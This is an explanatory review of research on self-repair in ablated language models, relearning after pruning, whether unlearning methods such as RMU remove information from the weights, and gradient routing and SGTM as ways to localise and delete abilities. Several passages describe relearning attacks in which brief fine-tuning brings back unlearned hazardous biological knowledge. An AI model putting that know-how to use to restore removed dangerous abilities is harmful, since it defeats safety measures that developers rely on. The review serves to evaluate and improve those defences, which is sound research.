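Sometimes a deletion fails immediately because other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a model recalling facts, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name-completion task as Munigety. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help produce the right name. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

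To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

| Hypothetical head | Effect of removing it, main heads present | Effect of removing it, main heads gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Always important | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They ranked the heads by growth and compared the ranking with the eight known backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, which is no better than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

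Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found that the remaining components compensated for the loss. This compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting. An average drop in score could therefore hide prompts on which the ability is almost intact.

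Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream from 10 to 8, everything left in it is 25% larger after normalisation than it would have been. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is gone.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition already exists in the intact model, so what looks like repair may not be a response to the damage. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later part subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction of 2, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no other part has taken over its function.

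A counterweight like this behaves differently from a backup in Gong and colleagues' test. Once the main head is gone, the counterweight has nothing to subtract from, so removing it matters less than before. For most of the eight known backups, removal mattered more after the main head was gone. Both kinds of compensation therefore probably occur in the same small model, but only backups allow an ability to survive a deletion.

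### Retraining after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether models recover from a successful deletion. They trained small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text, then removed the half of the neurons (units in a layer's output) that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, this lowered the labelling score from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the model with two passes through about 15,000 sentences raised the score to 0.915.

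The ability returned in a different place. The units that responded most to place names were most common in DistilBERT's last layer before the deletion, and two layers earlier after retraining. One unit that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Someone who monitored only the original units would have missed the ability's return.

It is less clear that anything survived the deletion. The intact model learned the labelling task in only three passes through the same sentences, so the damaged one may have learned it again. The selection of units is also questionable, because in DistilGPT2 removing the place-name units lowered the score less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than removing the same number of random units (from 0.443 to 0.219).

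Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with larger models specialised in mathematics and code. Removing the 10% of neurons most selective for a model's speciality made performance collapse completely. They also removed up to 35% of the least selective neurons, then retrained the models with LoRA for two passes through 7,000 to 7,500 examples. The table shows scores for the 35% deletion:

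| Qwen2.5 model | Intact | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Retraining restored between 40% and 60% of the performance lost through deletion. These figures measure recovery from general damage, since the deleted neurons were those least tied to the speciality. Some of the recovery may not involve mathematics or programming. After the deletion, the smaller code model repeated itself or failed to stop in 92% of its answers, and retraining reduced this to 1.5%.

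Neither study compared the damaged model with one that had never had the ability. *Lost but not erased* (2026) includes this comparison, using speech models that learned one language and then lost it while learning another. Models that had lost German relearned it faster than models with a different first language learned it. Most of this advantage came from the earliest layers, and replacing those layers reduced it. Training on German had therefore left useful traces in models that could no longer use the language.

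### Does unlearning take information out?

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. One common method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text and tries to preserve them on other text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied the logic of Zheng and colleagues' test of forgotten biographies to RMU and two other methods. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others that were unrelated to those 628.

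Recovery was measured as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one 52.8%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 79% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Even 79% would mean that most of the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

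For invented birthdays taught by recent fine-tuning, two of the three methods instead kept recovery below 35%, which would be roughly the guessing level if the original model scored close to 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Experiments that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on ordinary knowledge.

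Like Zheng and colleagues' test, this one doesn't work for skills such as mathematics or coding. For practical safety, though, it may be enough to know how little retraining brings an ability back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains each model on 50 documents for at most 500 steps, so that the result reflects how easily the knowledge can be recovered. Current methods do poorly by this standard. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three methods, including the one it introduces, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 200 training steps of eight examples each brought back nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. Applying the unlearning update again restored part of the unlearning effect, but this helps only developers who keep control of the weights.

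*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back unlearned content even when the text doesn't contain the unwanted facts, and traces this to similarities in syntax. A user could therefore undo a removal by accident. Newer methods slow the recovery but don't prevent it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), models treated with the new method had less of the unwanted knowledge after retraining than models treated with the method it builds on, although their accuracy on the unwanted facts was nearly the same before retraining.

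### Choosing the location before training

Developers can choose where in a network a model will learn an ability, rather than looking for the ability once the model is finished. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which chosen training texts change only chosen parts of the network, and developers delete those parts after training.

Suppose a model has two blocks, one to keep and one reserved for Spanish. On a Spanish word, the kept block adds k to the right answer's score and the reserved block adds f. Both start at 0, and training should bring their sum to 4. Ordinary training raises each to 2, so deleting the reserved block leaves half the score. With routing, Spanish text changes only the reserved block, so f rises to 4, k stays at 0, and deleting the reserved block removes the whole score.

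The method can also work when some Spanish text is unlabeled, even though training on that text may change both blocks. If the reserved block already contributes 4, there is no error to correct, and the kept block learns nothing. If it contributes only 3, training splits the missing 1 between the blocks, and the kept block's contribution rises to 0.5. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is the method's main potential advantage over data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training, because a filtered model learns fully from any text the filter misses.

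Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Blocks active | Blocks that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Both | Reserved |
| Labelled as wanted | Kept | Kept |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |

Switching off the reserved block while training on wanted text trains the kept block to work without it, so the later deletion does less damage. The original method stops the training signal as it passes backwards through the network, which also disturbs the updates to earlier layers. SGTM calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

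Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the total, as unwanted. When only some of these were labeled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering, even after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. When all were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for its general damage. The more text they routed, the worse the model became at the wanted stories.

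They also tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model with 700 million parameters. The deletion initially raised the loss by 1.69 on the unwanted text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it was hardly selective. Most of this effect disappeared after a short repair on web text and retraining on two unwanted documents. The loss remained 0.18 higher on the unwanted text and 0.03 higher on web text. An increase of 0.18 lowers the probability of the right token by about 17% on average.

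SGTM gave stronger results in smaller models. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved heads and neurons, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This percentage, which measures leakage, fell steadily as they increased the model size from 8 to 64 million parameters.

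They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped articles classed as biology, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three columns of figures show how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is desirable for biology but undesirable for other subjects. A negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one.

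| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The last column shows how many retraining steps, each with 260,000 tokens of biology, the model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. After RMU, this took only 50 steps. A strictly filtered model has seen very little biology, so it comes close to the control that most relearning studies lack. The SGTM model took as long as the filtered one, which is good evidence that the deletion removed the knowledge instead of blocking access to it.

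Even before the deletion, the model hardly knew biology, and an ordinary model could have matched it on the subject with 85% less compute. SGTM's default version therefore worked largely by preventing the model from learning biology well, whereas RMU had to remove that knowledge from a fully trained model. With a looser version of SGTM, an ordinary model would have needed 30% less compute to match it before the deletion and 88% less afterwards, but the relearning test used the default version. Another comparison used filtered models that were as good as the SGTM model at general knowledge. The SGTM model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

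The approaches also differ greatly in the work they require. RMU needed only 250 short training steps in this comparison, whereas filtering and routing both require labelled data and a decision before pretraining. Filtering improved general knowledge here because the model used the saved compute to train on other text, while SGTM made it slightly worse. Researchers have tested unlearning on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but routing only up to 700 million and SGTM only up to 254 million. Shilov and colleagues measured loss in the SGTM models because they were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

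It is uncertain whether SGTM's advantage over filtering would hold in larger models. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models may learn a dangerous ability from the few documents a filter misses. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as pretraining compute grew. It also found that filtering individual tokens preserved more wanted knowledge than dropping whole documents, which is the only kind of filtering Shilov and colleagues compared with SGTM. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that token-level filtering suppresses an ability less when the filtering begins later in pretraining. A model that has never learned a subject may still be able to use information about it in the prompt. Earlier work found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to have it too.
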